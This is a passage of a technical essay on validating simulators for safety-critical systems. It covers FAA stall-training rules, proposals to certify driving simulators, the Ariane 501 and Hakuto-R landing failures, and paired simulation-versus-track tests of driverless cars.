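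Simulators used for full-stall training must now model the aircraft to at least 10 degrees beyond the angle of attack at which it stalls. CAE, a simulator manufacturer, objected that a correct recovery reduces the angle immediately, so a fixed 10 degrees was inappropriate. The NTSB replied that in most of the incidents and accidents it had investigated, the angle peaked about 10 degrees past the stall, and that flight 3407 had reached 13. The FAA kept the 10-degree requirement. It noted that flight 3407 had reached its peak angle only after the pilot had made wrong inputs for 30 seconds, and that the airline industry's data guidelines had recommended the same range since 1986.

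Data for this region was harder to obtain. The FAA agreed to accept stall models from suppliers other than the aircraft's manufacturer if the models met its requirements and a suitably experienced pilot assessed the result. The pilot may fly the manufacturer's or developer's simulator instead of the training device if tests confirm that the two match. For older simulators, the FAA dropped its proposed objective tests of stalls in cruise and in turns because the data might not exist, but it still required a model and a pilot's assessment. Qualification beyond the stall therefore relies more on expert judgement and less on measurement than qualification for take-off does.

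The amendment also requires upset-recovery manoeuvres to be checked against the simulator's validation envelope, the range of angles that the data support. Instructors must be able to see how far they can trust the simulator during a manoeuvre, along with the aircraft's limits and the pilot's control inputs. An instructor with such a display could have noticed a pilot using full rudder. But an exercise that secretly disables the controls can mislead pilots even within the validated range of angles.

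### Whether realistic motion improves training

A simulator's moving platform can suggest acceleration by tilting and making short movements, but it cannot press pilots into their seats for several seconds as a real recovery does. The Flight Safety Foundation (2011) reported that ICATEE's members agreed pilots also needed some experience in a real aeroplane, both to feel the forces and to encounter genuine surprise.

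Engineers on the SUPRA project tried to improve the simulators instead. They extended an aerodynamic model beyond the normal flight envelope and asked highly experienced test pilots to judge the motion. The pilots found that ordinary six-legged platforms could give realistic feedback in stalls and upsets without unacceptable false sensations. They also thought highly of a centrifuge-based simulator that could reproduce up to 2.5 g.

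These judgements concern how realistic the motion feels. Testing whether motion produces better pilots requires a transfer-of-training experiment, in which similar groups train with and without it and then fly the same manoeuvre in an aircraft. Where that is too dangerous, a more accurate simulator has to replace the aircraft, so the experiment can't fully show whether the training carries over to real flight. Test pilots' ratings can't show whether motion improves training, since a trainee may learn the right response from a crude cue or the wrong one from a convincing cue. The NTSB's six-pilot trial can't show this either, because it recorded what pilots did in the simulator and included no later flight for comparison.

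### Proposals to qualify driving simulators in the same way

Several British groups have cited flight simulators as a model for testing driverless cars. Thales makes flight simulators, and its subsidiary XPI Simulation makes driving simulators. In *Getting there sooner*, Thales argued that formally certifying a car in simulation would need a benchmark for the simulator itself, and pointed to the objective and subjective criteria that aviation authorities already use.

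XPI, Thales and the University of Warwick explored the idea in a government-funded feasibility study called CAVinSE (Certification of Autonomous Vehicles in Synthetic Environments), which began in July 2018 and was to last 16 months. *Simulation-Based Autonomous Systems Testing* (Coley, Fulker and McConachie, 2019) reports the study's main recommendations, which were that regulators should certify a vehicle in phases, from single components to the complete system, and that any simulation tools they rely on should themselves be accredited. European type approval already accepted simulation for some purposes, such as roll-over tests of large vehicles, but it let manufacturers choose their own tools and submit a justification.

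For accreditation, developers would have to build the simulator by the procedures used for other safety-critical systems, then compare its outputs with real observations to demonstrate a "statistically significant correlation". The correlation requirement, if taken literally, is weaker than aviation's tolerances. A simulator that made every stopping distance 10% too short would correlate perfectly with track results, yet it would wrongly pass some cars that would hit a pedestrian. A fixed limit on the error in metres would catch this.

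Another CAVinSE paper shows how early the work was. *Certifying a Synthetic Environment for CAV Validation and Verification* (Groenewald, Dhadyalla and colleagues, 2019) cited the European flight-simulator specification as a precedent, then looked for test scenarios that a certified driving simulator would have to reproduce. It examined 67 standards and used 12, most of them for driver-assistance features such as cruise control and emergency braking. The 12 covered only three kinds of moving target: a typical car, a motorcycle and an adult pedestrian. One cruise-control test specified a flat, dry road and visibility of more than a kilometre. The paper left the required accuracy of the simulated sensors for later work and described its results as a foundation for a certification framework, "by no means the full solution".

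Later work pursued the same idea. The study's successor, OmniCAV, set out to build a simulation platform that used a digital twin (a virtual copy of a real environment) and could expose unintended behaviour, according to *Testing unintended consequences in simulation* (2020). WMG's *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (2023), from the same Warwick group, recommended a qualification process for virtual test environments on land, at sea and in the air.

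### What carries over from aviation

Much of the procedure has a workable counterpart on the road, though each part becomes harder to apply.

| Aviation practice | Possible counterpart for a driving simulator | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-test recordings of one aircraft type | Instrumented runs of one car model, with its sensor data | Recordings must also cover roads, weather and other road users |
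| Tolerances published before the test | A maximum error in stopping distance, or in the distance at which the software detects a pedestrian | An error that is harmless in an easy scenario can reverse the verdict in a close one |
| Levels tied to training tasks | Approval for lane-keeping on motorways by day, but not for pedestrians at night | A city contains many more kinds of task |
| Recurrent checks against a master guide | Repeating the reference tests after a change to the graphics or sensor models | A new version of the driving software may need a new comparison too |

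The procedure works best for the car's own motion. A braking car, like an aircraft taking off, behaves much the same way from one run to the next, and engineers can record its speed and distance. If the simulated car stops outside the tolerance, they know which quantity is wrong and can look for the cause. Flight 587 also suggests that an approval should cover how the simulator presents a scenario as well as its equations. A driving simulator with an accurate brake model could still mislead if its pedestrians always stepped out when the car could easily stop.

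### Where the comparison breaks down

After the simulator check, a new airline pilot is still watched by others during a route check and supervised flying. This protection is imperfect. In 1997 a captain noticed the first officer's rudder use and advised him to be gentler, but the habit resurfaced four years later. A driverless car approved in a simulator may not have even this protection. If it passes wrongly and goes into service without a safety driver, another road user may be the first to discover the error.

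Other traffic is a larger obstacle. A manufacturer can measure how one aircraft responds to its controls, and others of the same type will respond in nearly the same way. A human driver who sees a car edging into a junction may brake, speed up or wave it through, and may choose differently the next day. Engineers therefore have to compare the range of simulated and real reactions and how often each occurs, rather than require one simulated driver to match one recording within a few per cent. The reactions and their frequency may also vary between cities or change as people get used to driverless cars. Coley and colleagues listed human behaviour, sensor models and the physical environment as unsolved problems.

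A flight simulator's visual scene only has to work for human eyes, so an experienced pilot can judge it. But a neural network trained to recognise pedestrians may depend on fine texture, image noise or edge sharpness, and a person cannot tell by looking whether a synthetic image has preserved the details the network uses. The more relevant check is to give the network real and simulated views of the same scene and compare its outputs. Unlike a pilot's eyes, however, a network can change with each software update. It may depend on different details after retraining, so an earlier successful comparison may not apply to the current software.

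The limits of a driving simulator's validated range are also harder to identify than a flight simulator's. A flight instructor can see on a display when the simulated aircraft's angle of attack or sideslip has gone beyond the flight data. A street cannot be described by so few numbers, so a wet reflection or a pedestrian's unusual coat can take a driving simulator outside its validated range without anyone noticing.

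### Replies from supporters of the precedent

Supporters of qualification can answer some of these objections. Thales argued that sending out cars with a human "babysitting" would never generate enough data, so the realistic alternative to a qualified simulator may be an unqualified one. This is a good reason to set standards, but it leaves open how much a regulator should conclude from a pass.

Coley and colleagues pointed to OmniCAV's plan to make simulated road users more realistic by applying machine learning to observed traffic. This could be better than writing their behaviour by hand, but the recordings show only how people behaved around the vehicles present at the time. A new driverless car that brakes more abruptly or leaves larger gaps may provoke reactions that were not recorded, and the learned model would also need to be checked against those.

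They proposed that engineers first test a sensor with a highly detailed model, then use a simpler, approximate one when simulating the whole vehicle. This would save a great deal of computing and is reasonable if the car's software uses only the distance and speed of nearby objects. It is riskier if the software works directly from images, because the simpler model may omit the details that cause the software to fail.

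Supporters also propose limiting each approval to a stated ODD and to specific scenarios within it, as the FAA limits a simulator to listed tasks. This seems the most promising part of the precedent. A regulator could approve a simulator for testing how one car model brakes on dry asphalt, using evidence much like that used for a simulated take-off. To approve a simulator for testing the same car at a crowded junction at dusk, the regulator would first have to decide what counts as the equivalent of flight-test data.

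## Ariane 501 and the Hakuto-R lunar lander: software that passed in simulation

A new rocket or lunar lander has no earlier flights to check a simulator against. Engineers test its guidance software on the ground, largely in simulation, and the software's first real run is the mission itself. The Ariane 5 rocket lost in 1996 and the Hakuto-R lunar lander lost in 2023 had both completed many simulated flights. Ariane's flight simulations left out the component that failed, and most of Hakuto-R's landing tests were for a site the mission had since abandoned.

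### How Ariane 5 lost its guidance

Ariane 5 made its first flight, numbered 501, from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996. Less than 40 seconds after the engines began igniting, it swerved, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, known by its French initials SRI. The SRI calculates the rocket's attitude and velocity from gyroscope and accelerometer readings, and the main computer uses this data to steer by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two SRIs, one as a backup, and both ran practically the same software as the SRI on Ariane 4.

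Part of that software aligned the SRI before launch by finding north and the direction of gravity while the rocket stood still. Its results were meaningless after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this meant that if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

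The alignment function calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so the horizontal bias exceeded the limit. This caused an error, and the SRI's computer shut down, as its specification required. The backup SRI had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The main computer swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned so far out of line with the airflow that it broke up.

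The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. For one of the three, the horizontal bias, that reasoning held only for Ariane 4. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the SRI's specification.

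### Why the flight simulations left out the real unit

The project tested its equipment in stages, each meant to cover what the previous one could not. In the first stage, the SRI passed environmental tests more severe than the conditions expected on Ariane 5, but nobody tested it on an Ariane 5 countdown and flight because the specification did not mention the trajectory.

Later, a simulation facility ran many closed-loop flights of the whole rocket, including the planned trajectory, disturbed trajectories and equipment failures. Many of the rocket's components were physically present, but specially written software replaced the two SRIs. Engineers connected a real SRI to the main computer in some open-loop tests, but these apparently checked only the wiring and the exchange of messages. So no test before the launch combined the real SRI with the Ariane 5 trajectory.

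| Test | SRI | Ariane 5 trajectory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment tests | Real | No | Passed |
| Connection tests with the main computer | Real | No | Passed |
| Closed-loop flight simulations | Simulated | Yes | Passed |
| Simulations after the accident | Real software | Yes, as flown | Reproduced the failure |

The original plan had been to include the real SRIs in the flight simulations. A test bench cannot reproduce a rocket's acceleration, but engineers can feed a unit artificial signals in place of those from its accelerometers. For the gyroscopes, they could either mount the unit on a moving table, which is accurate but expensive, or use artificial signals again. The project chose artificial signals for both, then dropped the plan in 1992 for four reasons:

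- The SRI should count as fully qualified on the strength of its own tests.
- The electronics producing the test signals were not precise enough to check the accuracy of navigation.
- Engineers could simulate the SRI's failure modes only with a model, not with real equipment.
- The SRI worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulator in steps of 6, which complicated the connection and might reduce precision further.

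The Inquiry Board accepted that these arguments were technically valid but thought it clearly better to sacrifice some accuracy and test the whole system together. Engineers could have demonstrated the precision of the guidance separately, by analysis and computer simulation. Imprecise signals would probably still have revealed an error caused by a fivefold difference in velocity. The third reason justified using a model to simulate failures, but not ordinary flights.

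The first reason was the most damaging. The SRI had passed its own tests, but those tests had not included the new trajectory, so passing them did not show that it would work on Ariane 5. Its years of success on Ariane 4 had the same limitation. The Board said that engineers may use simulated components where real ones are impractical, but "only after a careful check" that earlier tests have fully covered the real component.

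A test of the SRI alone would have exposed the fault. The supplier could have put the unit on a turntable and fed it accelerometer signals calculated from the predicted Ariane 5 flight. The simulations after the accident needed even less equipment, since they ran the SRI's software on a computer with trajectory data from the flight. The Board recommended including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, and running complete closed-loop simulations before every mission with as much real equipment as possible. The European Space Agency accepted all the recommendations, according to its *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report*.

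Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, a report for the French computing institute INRIA, treated the loss as a failure of system engineering more than of software engineering. The absence of Ariane 5's trajectory from the SRI's specification supports this view, because even thorough testing against that specification would not have found the fault.

### A correct reading rejected above the Moon

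The Tokyo company ispace built the Hakuto-R lander, which attempted to land on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. It calculated its altitude from an inertial unit and compared the result with measurements from a laser rangefinder. SpaceNews reported that the two figures agreed until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas crater, where it was due to land. The ground dropped about 3 kilometres at the rim, so the measured altitude rose by the same amount.

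The software contained a filter that rejected any measurement too far from the calculated altitude. According to ispace's analysis (2023), published a month later, the filter was meant to keep the lander stable if the rangefinder failed. The rangefinder was working correctly, but from then on the software rejected its measurements. When the calculated altitude reached zero, the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. It had slowed to less than 1 metre per second, the right speed for just above the ground. At that speed it would have needed well over an hour to reach the surface. It ran out of propellant and fell, hitting the Moon at more than 100 metres per second.

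ispace had originally planned to land on Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. It moved the landing to Atlas after the critical design review of February 2021, to get more value from the mission for itself and its customers. Accounts differ on how late this happened. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, a newsletter about lunar exploration, put the choice of the final site just a month before the launch in December 2022, while Quartz put it months before.

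Mehta also reported that the landing simulations used real terrain data, and that ispace had tested extensively for the original site. Those results were reasonable evidence about a landing on the plain, but little evidence about a descent into a crater. ispace concluded that its simulations "did not adequately incorporate the lunar environment on the navigation route". Courthouse News reported more bluntly that they had not incorporated the new site's terrain. Going by ispace's wording, some simulations may have covered Atlas but not the approach over its rim. The American engineering organisation Draper had developed the software, but ispace took the blame because it had set the requirements.

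### Which further simulations would have helped

Running more of the same simulations would not have saved either mission, because they did not cover the situation that caused the loss. Ariane's engineers could have simulated thousands more flights with different winds and engine performance, or made the simulated SRI more precise, without running the alignment code. ispace could have simulated thousands more descents to Lacus Somniorum with different amounts of sensor noise, but none would have included the 3-kilometre drop in the ground.

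Ariane's simulations needed the real SRI or its software. Adding real hardware would have helped Hakuto-R much less, because its rangefinder worked. A simulated descent along the new route would probably have exposed the problem if it had included the filter and the height of the crater rim. An accurate model of the landing site alone would not have been enough, because the cliff was on the way there. ispace could also have found the weakness before choosing a final site, by making the simulated ground drop suddenly and checking whether the software kept using the rangefinder.

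In both failures, a safeguard against broken hardware disabled equipment that was working. Shutting down an SRI made sense if that unit had a random fault and the other could take over, but it offered no protection when both units ran the same software and received the same input. Engineers usually test this kind of safeguard by simulating a fault and checking that the system isolates it. They also need to supply correct but unexpected data and check that the safeguard does not disable working equipment.

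The evidence was also inadequate for different reasons. Ariane 5's engineers knew from the start that its trajectory differed from Ariane 4's, but the partners decided to leave the new trajectory out of the SRI's requirements. Hakuto-R's simulations suited the mission when ispace planned them, but they became outdated when the company moved the landing site, even though the lander's software might not have changed.

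### The second lander

After the crash, ispace said it would improve the software and simulate a wider range of landings. It also chose the approach to the next landing site carefully, as reported in Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*. The second lander, Resilience, descended towards Mare Frigoris, a plain, on 6 June 2025. The corrected software worked and the terrain on the approach caused no problems, according to ispace's briefing slides, *Mission 2 “SMBC x HAKUTO-R VENTURE MOON” 技術要因分析の報告会* (2025), but the lander crashed because its rangefinder started working too late.

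This rangefinder was a different model from the earlier one, which the supplier had discontinued (Mehta, 2025, *Moon Monday #228*). The new model should have given valid readings by an altitude of 3 kilometres but gave none until about 900 metres. At 650 metres the lander was descending at 66 metres per second instead of the planned 44, and it could not slow down in time.

The 3-kilometre figure came from tests on Earth. With a stationary rangefinder, ispace had measured distances of up to 7.5 kilometres to surfaces about as reflective as it expected the landing site to be. The manufacturer suggested that the rangefinder would, in the worst case, lose 30% of its range at speed. ispace assumed a 60% loss, which left 3 kilometres.

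Nobody had tested the rangefinder in the conditions where the lander needed it. The manufacturer had found no loss of performance at 320 km/h, and ispace had found none at 200 km/h, but both tests covered distances only up to about 1.5 kilometres. On the Moon, the rangefinder had to work from at least 3 kilometres up, at speeds of 250 km/h or more. ispace considered tests with an aircraft but could not devise a practical plan.

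The calculation also allowed for speed but not for unexpectedly dark ground. In ispace's tests on less reflective surfaces, the stationary rangefinder reached only 4.5 kilometres at one site and 3 kilometres at another. Applying the same 60% reduction gives 1.8 and 1.2 kilometres, much closer to what happened. This does not prove that dark ground caused the crash, because ispace could not rule out a weaker laser than the first lander's, a shallower beam angle, poor performance at high speed or radiation damage during the flight.

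More landing simulations would not have revealed the problem if they assumed that the rangefinder worked from 3 kilometres. A simulation in which it started working at 1 kilometre could have shown that such an error in the estimate would make the lander crash. Tests from an aircraft might have corrected the estimate, but they could not have revealed radiation damage on the way to the Moon. Mehta suggested checking the rangefinder in lunar orbit before the descent, but acknowledged that this might have been impractical. Resilience began its descent from about 100 kilometres, far beyond the rangefinder's specified maximum range of 14 kilometres, so the lander would first have needed to move to a much lower orbit.

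ispace then commissioned a review by a task force that included engineers from the American, European and Japanese space agencies. Its seven recommendations, summarised in ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026), included more resources for testing, a better process for choosing suppliers, and better design and validation of fault detection. The task force also recommended terrain-relative navigation, in which a lander works out its position from the ground below. ispace said it would install a system of this kind, which was already in development, and put testing and flight operations under a single unit.

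## Simulated driving tests repeated on a test track

Developers of a driverless car can use paired tests to check whether their simulator is right, by staging a simulated scenario on a closed track. ispace could not do the equivalent before launch, which would have meant flying its lander over a real crater rim.

### A hesitant pedestrian in California

Researchers from the University of California, the electronics company LG and a regional branch of the American Automobile Association ran an early experiment of this kind with a full-size car. They simulated 1,294 versions of one encounter, picked seven, and drove them a total of 23 times on a test track (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020, *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*).

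The car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses in front of it, stops partway and then walks on. The team described the encounter in Scenic, a programming language for road scenes, and let three values vary. The pedestrian could set off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walk 4 to 7 metres before hesitating, and hesitate for 1 to 3 seconds. A program called VerifAI drew values at random from these ranges, ran each combination in the LGSVL driving simulator and recorded how close the car came to the pedestrian.

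The team counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so a pedestrian 2.5 metres ahead of that centre is almost touching the car. The side is only 0.95 metres from the centre, so a run could count as unsafe even with a metre between the car and a pedestrian beside it.

About 2% of the simulated runs were unsafe. They followed no simple pattern, and a few hand-picked tests might easily have missed them. For the track, the team chose two unsafe cases (F1 and F2), three safe cases whose settings were close to those of unsafe ones (M1 to M3), and two safe cases surrounded by other safe ones (S1 and S2). A small change in when the pedestrian set off or stopped would have made an M case unsafe.

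The track was GoMentum Station, a test site near San Francisco. The simulator contained a digital twin of the track, built from lidar scans and photographs. The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving program from the Chinese company Baidu. A motor pulled an articulated dummy across the road on a low platform. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day to drive it about 25 times.

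| Case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distance in each track run (m) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 |

In the first run of F1, the car braked, crept forward several times while the dummy hesitated, and then hit it. None of the other runs ended in a collision, though some were near misses.

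### What the verdicts show

Applying the 2.5-metre rule to every track run gives a two-by-two table.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 (false alarms) | 8 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 (false confidence) | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 6 | 17 | 23 |

When the simulator judged a case unsafe, 62.5% of the track runs were also unsafe. When it judged a case safe, 93.3% of the runs were safe. These figures are rough. The 15 runs of cases judged safe repeat only five simulated cases, so they are not fully independent. Even if they were, one unsafe run in 15 would be compatible with a true rate of unsafe runs anywhere from under 1% to about 32%.

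The three false alarms are also weaker evidence against the simulator than they seem. F1 produced a collision on one track run and left more than 6 metres to spare on another, so the simulator correctly classed the case as dangerous. Both cases that were unsafe in simulation had at least one unsafe track run, as did one of the five that were safe in simulation. The results in the table could have been quite different if the team had driven each case only once.

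The one instance of false confidence is more worrying. In simulation, M3 left 5.85 metres between the car and the pedestrian, the second-largest distance of the seven cases and larger than in S1, which the team considered robustly safe. On the track, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian in the first run of M3. An engineer would have had no reason to suspect M3 from the simulated distance alone, but could have suspected it because neighbouring cases were unsafe. This gives some support to this way of choosing track tests, though it rests on a single case.

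The table is good evidence that simulation can find faults. Only 2% of simulated cases were unsafe and each track run took 10 to 15 minutes, so five dangerous runs from eight attempts is a good result. The table is much weaker evidence of how often the car would fail. About 1,268 of the simulated cases were safe. If one in 15 of those failed on the track, they would account for about 85 failures, compared with about 16 from the cases the simulator had flagged. The true proportion is probably lower than one in 15, because ten of the 15 runs behind that figure used cases chosen for being close to failure. But even a small rate of false passes could outnumber all the failures the simulator caught.

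A simulation and a track test can also agree on whether a run is safe while the vehicle behaves very differently in each. All five track runs of M2 were safe, as the simulator predicted, but the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, compared with 4.8 metres in simulation.

### Why the runs differed

Some of the variation came from the track equipment. Fremont and colleagues wanted the dummy to set off when the car reached a certain distance, but the platform could not do this, so someone started a countdown when the car moved off and pressed a button when it ended. To remove this timing error from the comparison, they measured how the dummy had moved in four track runs and used the measurements to re-simulate each run five times.

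The team compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two paths in both position and time. If one path departs from the other by 1 metre at a single point, or runs 1 second late throughout, the distance is 1. The distance between the real and simulated paths averaged from 5 to 11, depending on the run, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations of the same run. The team concluded that the simulator produced broadly similar behaviour but was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

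The repeated simulations differed from one another even though the simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. In the simulator, Apollo would not set off from the car's real starting position, so the team had to move the starting point slightly. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model the slight uphill slope properly.

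The team replayed the recordings of the six unsafe track runs to look for causes. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, including the near miss in M3, it kept switching between giving way and going first. These explanations are the team's hypotheses, but they suggest that more realistic sensor images alone would not have been enough to predict most of the failures. A planner that keeps switching between decisions can also turn a small difference in timing into a different outcome.

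### The German proving-ground comparison

VVM, a German research project on methods for verifying automated vehicles, made a similar comparison with two moving cars. For *Empirical Simulation Validation* (2023), Hungar, Temme and colleagues ran the same driving software in a research car and in simulation. The software was designed for SAE Level 4, meaning the car drives itself without human help within its operational design domain (ODD). The seven scenarios included following another car, passing a parked vehicle and turning left across oncoming traffic.

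The simulator replayed the other car's movements exactly as the team had recorded them on the proving ground. This is a sensible way to isolate differences in the system under test, because the other car moves the same way in both tests. However, the other car could not react to the simulated one. If the simulated car had pulled out later than the real one did, the other car's movements would not have changed.

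Hungar and colleagues gave detailed results for the left turn. Both in simulation and on the track, the software judged the gap large enough and turned ahead of the oncoming car, following nearly the same path. The simulated and real speeds stayed within 1 metre per second of each other, although the car started at different times and accelerated with different smoothness. The team called the 1 metre per second limit illustrative, and it would need justification before being used for approval. A speed error of that size lasting five seconds would put the car 5 metres from its simulated position, which could determine whether it cleared the junction. Aviation regulators and Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, publish their tolerances before testing.

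The lidar detections differed between the two versions, even though the decisions were the same. The sensor models produced too few ghost objects, or detections of things that are not there. A ghost can appear when a laser pulse bounces off a shiny surface and returns by an indirect route. Ghosts made no difference to this left turn, but the gap was large. A ghost in the junction might make a real car brake halfway across, and a simulator that produces too few ghosts would rarely show this.

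The team concluded that simulation can replicate reality accurately if the models are valid and engineers use them within their limits. Seven scenarios on one proving ground cannot establish those limits for a whole ODD. *Providing Evidence for the Validity of the Virtual Verification* (Neurohr, de Graaff and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing each simulated run with recordings of sufficiently similar real runs, and uses two rules to extend the result of one real run to a set of simulated runs. In a proof of concept, this method needed less real data than a naive comparison. The difficulty is deciding what counts as similar. M3 and its neighbours at GoMentum differed only slightly in the pedestrian's timing, yet only some were safe.

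### Hundreds of runs with model cars

Researchers with model cars can do many more physical runs, including ones that end in a crash. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a Donkey Car, an open-source, one-sixteenth-scale car, on an 11-metre indoor circuit with no other traffic. They tested three neural networks that steer from camera images, on the physical car and in a simulator with a matching track and camera.

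In normal conditions, every network drove 50 laps without leaving the track in either environment. The distributions of steering commands were statistically indistinguishable, but the physical cars took less smooth paths, with sharper angles and more corrections. Comparing only the steering commands would therefore have overstated how closely the simulator matched reality. The path comparison is imprecise because the physical car could not measure its position on the track. The team estimated it from camera images with another network, which had an average error of 2.3 centimetres on a track 52 centimetres wide.

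They then distorted the camera images during driving with 19 effects, such as blur and artificial fog, each at five strengths. In 58% of the 285 pairs of laps, the outcome was equally severe in both environments. It was worse on the physical car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. Adding up the published results for the three networks shows that the mismatch was concentrated in two kinds of distortion.

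| Distortion of the camera image | Laps in each environment | Simulated car left the track for good | Physical car left the track for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 39 | 41 |
| Blur | 75 | 36 | 57 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Brightness, contrast and colour saturation | 45 | 21 | 36 |
| Lower resolution and similar effects | 45 | 6 | 8 |

The totals differed widely for blur and lighting. They matched well for weather, but both cars received the same computer-generated fog and rain, so the experiment did not test whether a simulator can reproduce real fog. Similar totals also do not prove that the same individual tests failed.

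The study also tested adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image calculated to make a network steer wrongly. The attack did more harm in simulation than on the physical car in 16 of 36 pairs, and it did more harm on the physical car in none. Clean synthetic images may be easier to manipulate than noisy real ones. Because the simulator understated the harm from blur and overstated the harm from attacks, no single correction factor would fix both errors.

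Stocco and colleagues also looked for a way to choose which simulated passes to check on the physical car. Of 86 simulated passes, 25 failed on the physical car. By repeating only the tests in which the network had been least certain in simulation, they could skip 44 of the 86 and still catch 21 of the 25 failures. They described the loss as about 5%, which is four missed failures out of 86 tests. Those four are 16% of the failures, and in all of them the car left the track and did not recover. Missing that share of failures may be acceptable for saving time during development, but not for approving a car.

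For this comparison, the team trained each network twice, once on simulated images for the simulated car and once on real images for the physical one. Some of the mismatch may come from differences between the two versions of each network rather than from the simulator. The GoMentum experiment avoided this weakness.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) later investigated which part of the simulator mattered most. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, they drove a similar model car around obstacles in four ways. The first was fully simulated. In the second, the real car moved around a room, but its software received only simulated sensor data. In the third, called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. In the fourth, everything was real. Using real motion helped less than using real sensor data,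 and mixed reality came closest to reproducing the failures in the fully real tests.

That ranking may not hold for a full-size car at speed, because a skidding car is harder to simulate than a model car at walking pace. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared simulated stunts, such as a J-turn (a half-spin out of reverse), with the same manoeuvres in a real vehicle. The simulated and real vehicles turned through the same angle, but the simulated one had a peak sideways acceleration 3.5 to 11 times the real figure and only about a tenth of the real body roll. An engineer using that simulator to assess rollover risk would have been badly misled, and could not have found the error from the simulated data alone.

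### How errors enter through cameras, lidar and timing

A camera simulator has to calculate how light from the sun, sky and street lamps reaches the lens after bouncing off every visible surface. Engineers from several companies, interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), said lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour were costly or difficult to reproduce. They also discussed Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from photographs, but said reflections, material properties and objects that change shape remained difficult to reproduce.

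The camera then adds imperfections such as noise, blur and abrupt changes in exposure. The results for blur and lighting suggest that a neural network may fail only when these are present.

Lidar simulators have different weaknesses. They must predict both where each laser pulse lands and whether enough light returns to register, since dark, wet or glossy surfaces can return too little. Early versions of CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, calculated the returns from moving objects using the simplified shapes meant for detecting collisions. *LiDARsim* (2020) criticised these returns as unrealistic and instead built its virtual scenes from real recordings. A simulated pedestrian with a smooth, boxy shape may be easier or harder to detect than a real one, depending on what the detector has learned.

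Even when a simulation closely matches the geometry of a real scene, its lidar data can differ from real data in ways that affect an object detector. *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (2023) compared real and simulated lidar data from identical scenarios, so that differences in traffic or road layout could not affect the result. Detectors trained on the simulated data had an average precision, a measure that accounts for both missed objects and false detections, about 14% lower than those trained on real data. This result concerns training detectors in simulation and does not establish how many test verdicts would change.

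Timing errors are easier to overlook because they don't show in any single image. At GoMentum, Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation. Several of the engineers' examples in *In the Driver's Seat* involved compressing a neural network to fit the car's computer, which can change both its speed and its output. At 50 km/h, an extra delay of a tenth of a second moves the car 1.4 metres before it starts to brake. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 13 metres away, the simulated car stopped with 0.9 metres to spare, so that delay alone would cause a collision. The 2025 model-car experiment could not detect this kind of error because the team ran the driving software on the same workstation in all four set-ups to keep the delays comparable.

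### The right output for the wrong reason

Paired tests usually compare what the system did. A network might steer at the same angle for a real photograph and its synthetic copy, but rely on lane markings in the photograph and a pattern in the sky in the copy. The agreement would then be partly luck and might not hold at the next bend. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether a system uses the same evidence in both images.

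The team started from 96 frames of KITTI, a set of real driving recordings, and matching frames from Virtual KITTI 2, a synthetic version with the same camera movements. Ten image generators, trained in different ways, each produced a synthetic counterpart for every frame. The team then gave the real and generated images to three perception systems. One predicted a steering angle, one marked the drivable road and one marked the lane lines.

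To find the evidence behind an output, a program searched for a small change to the image that would shift the output by a set amount. The places it had to alter most form a map of what the system was relying on. The team reduced each map to a grid of 16 by 16 squares and compared the real and synthetic versions:

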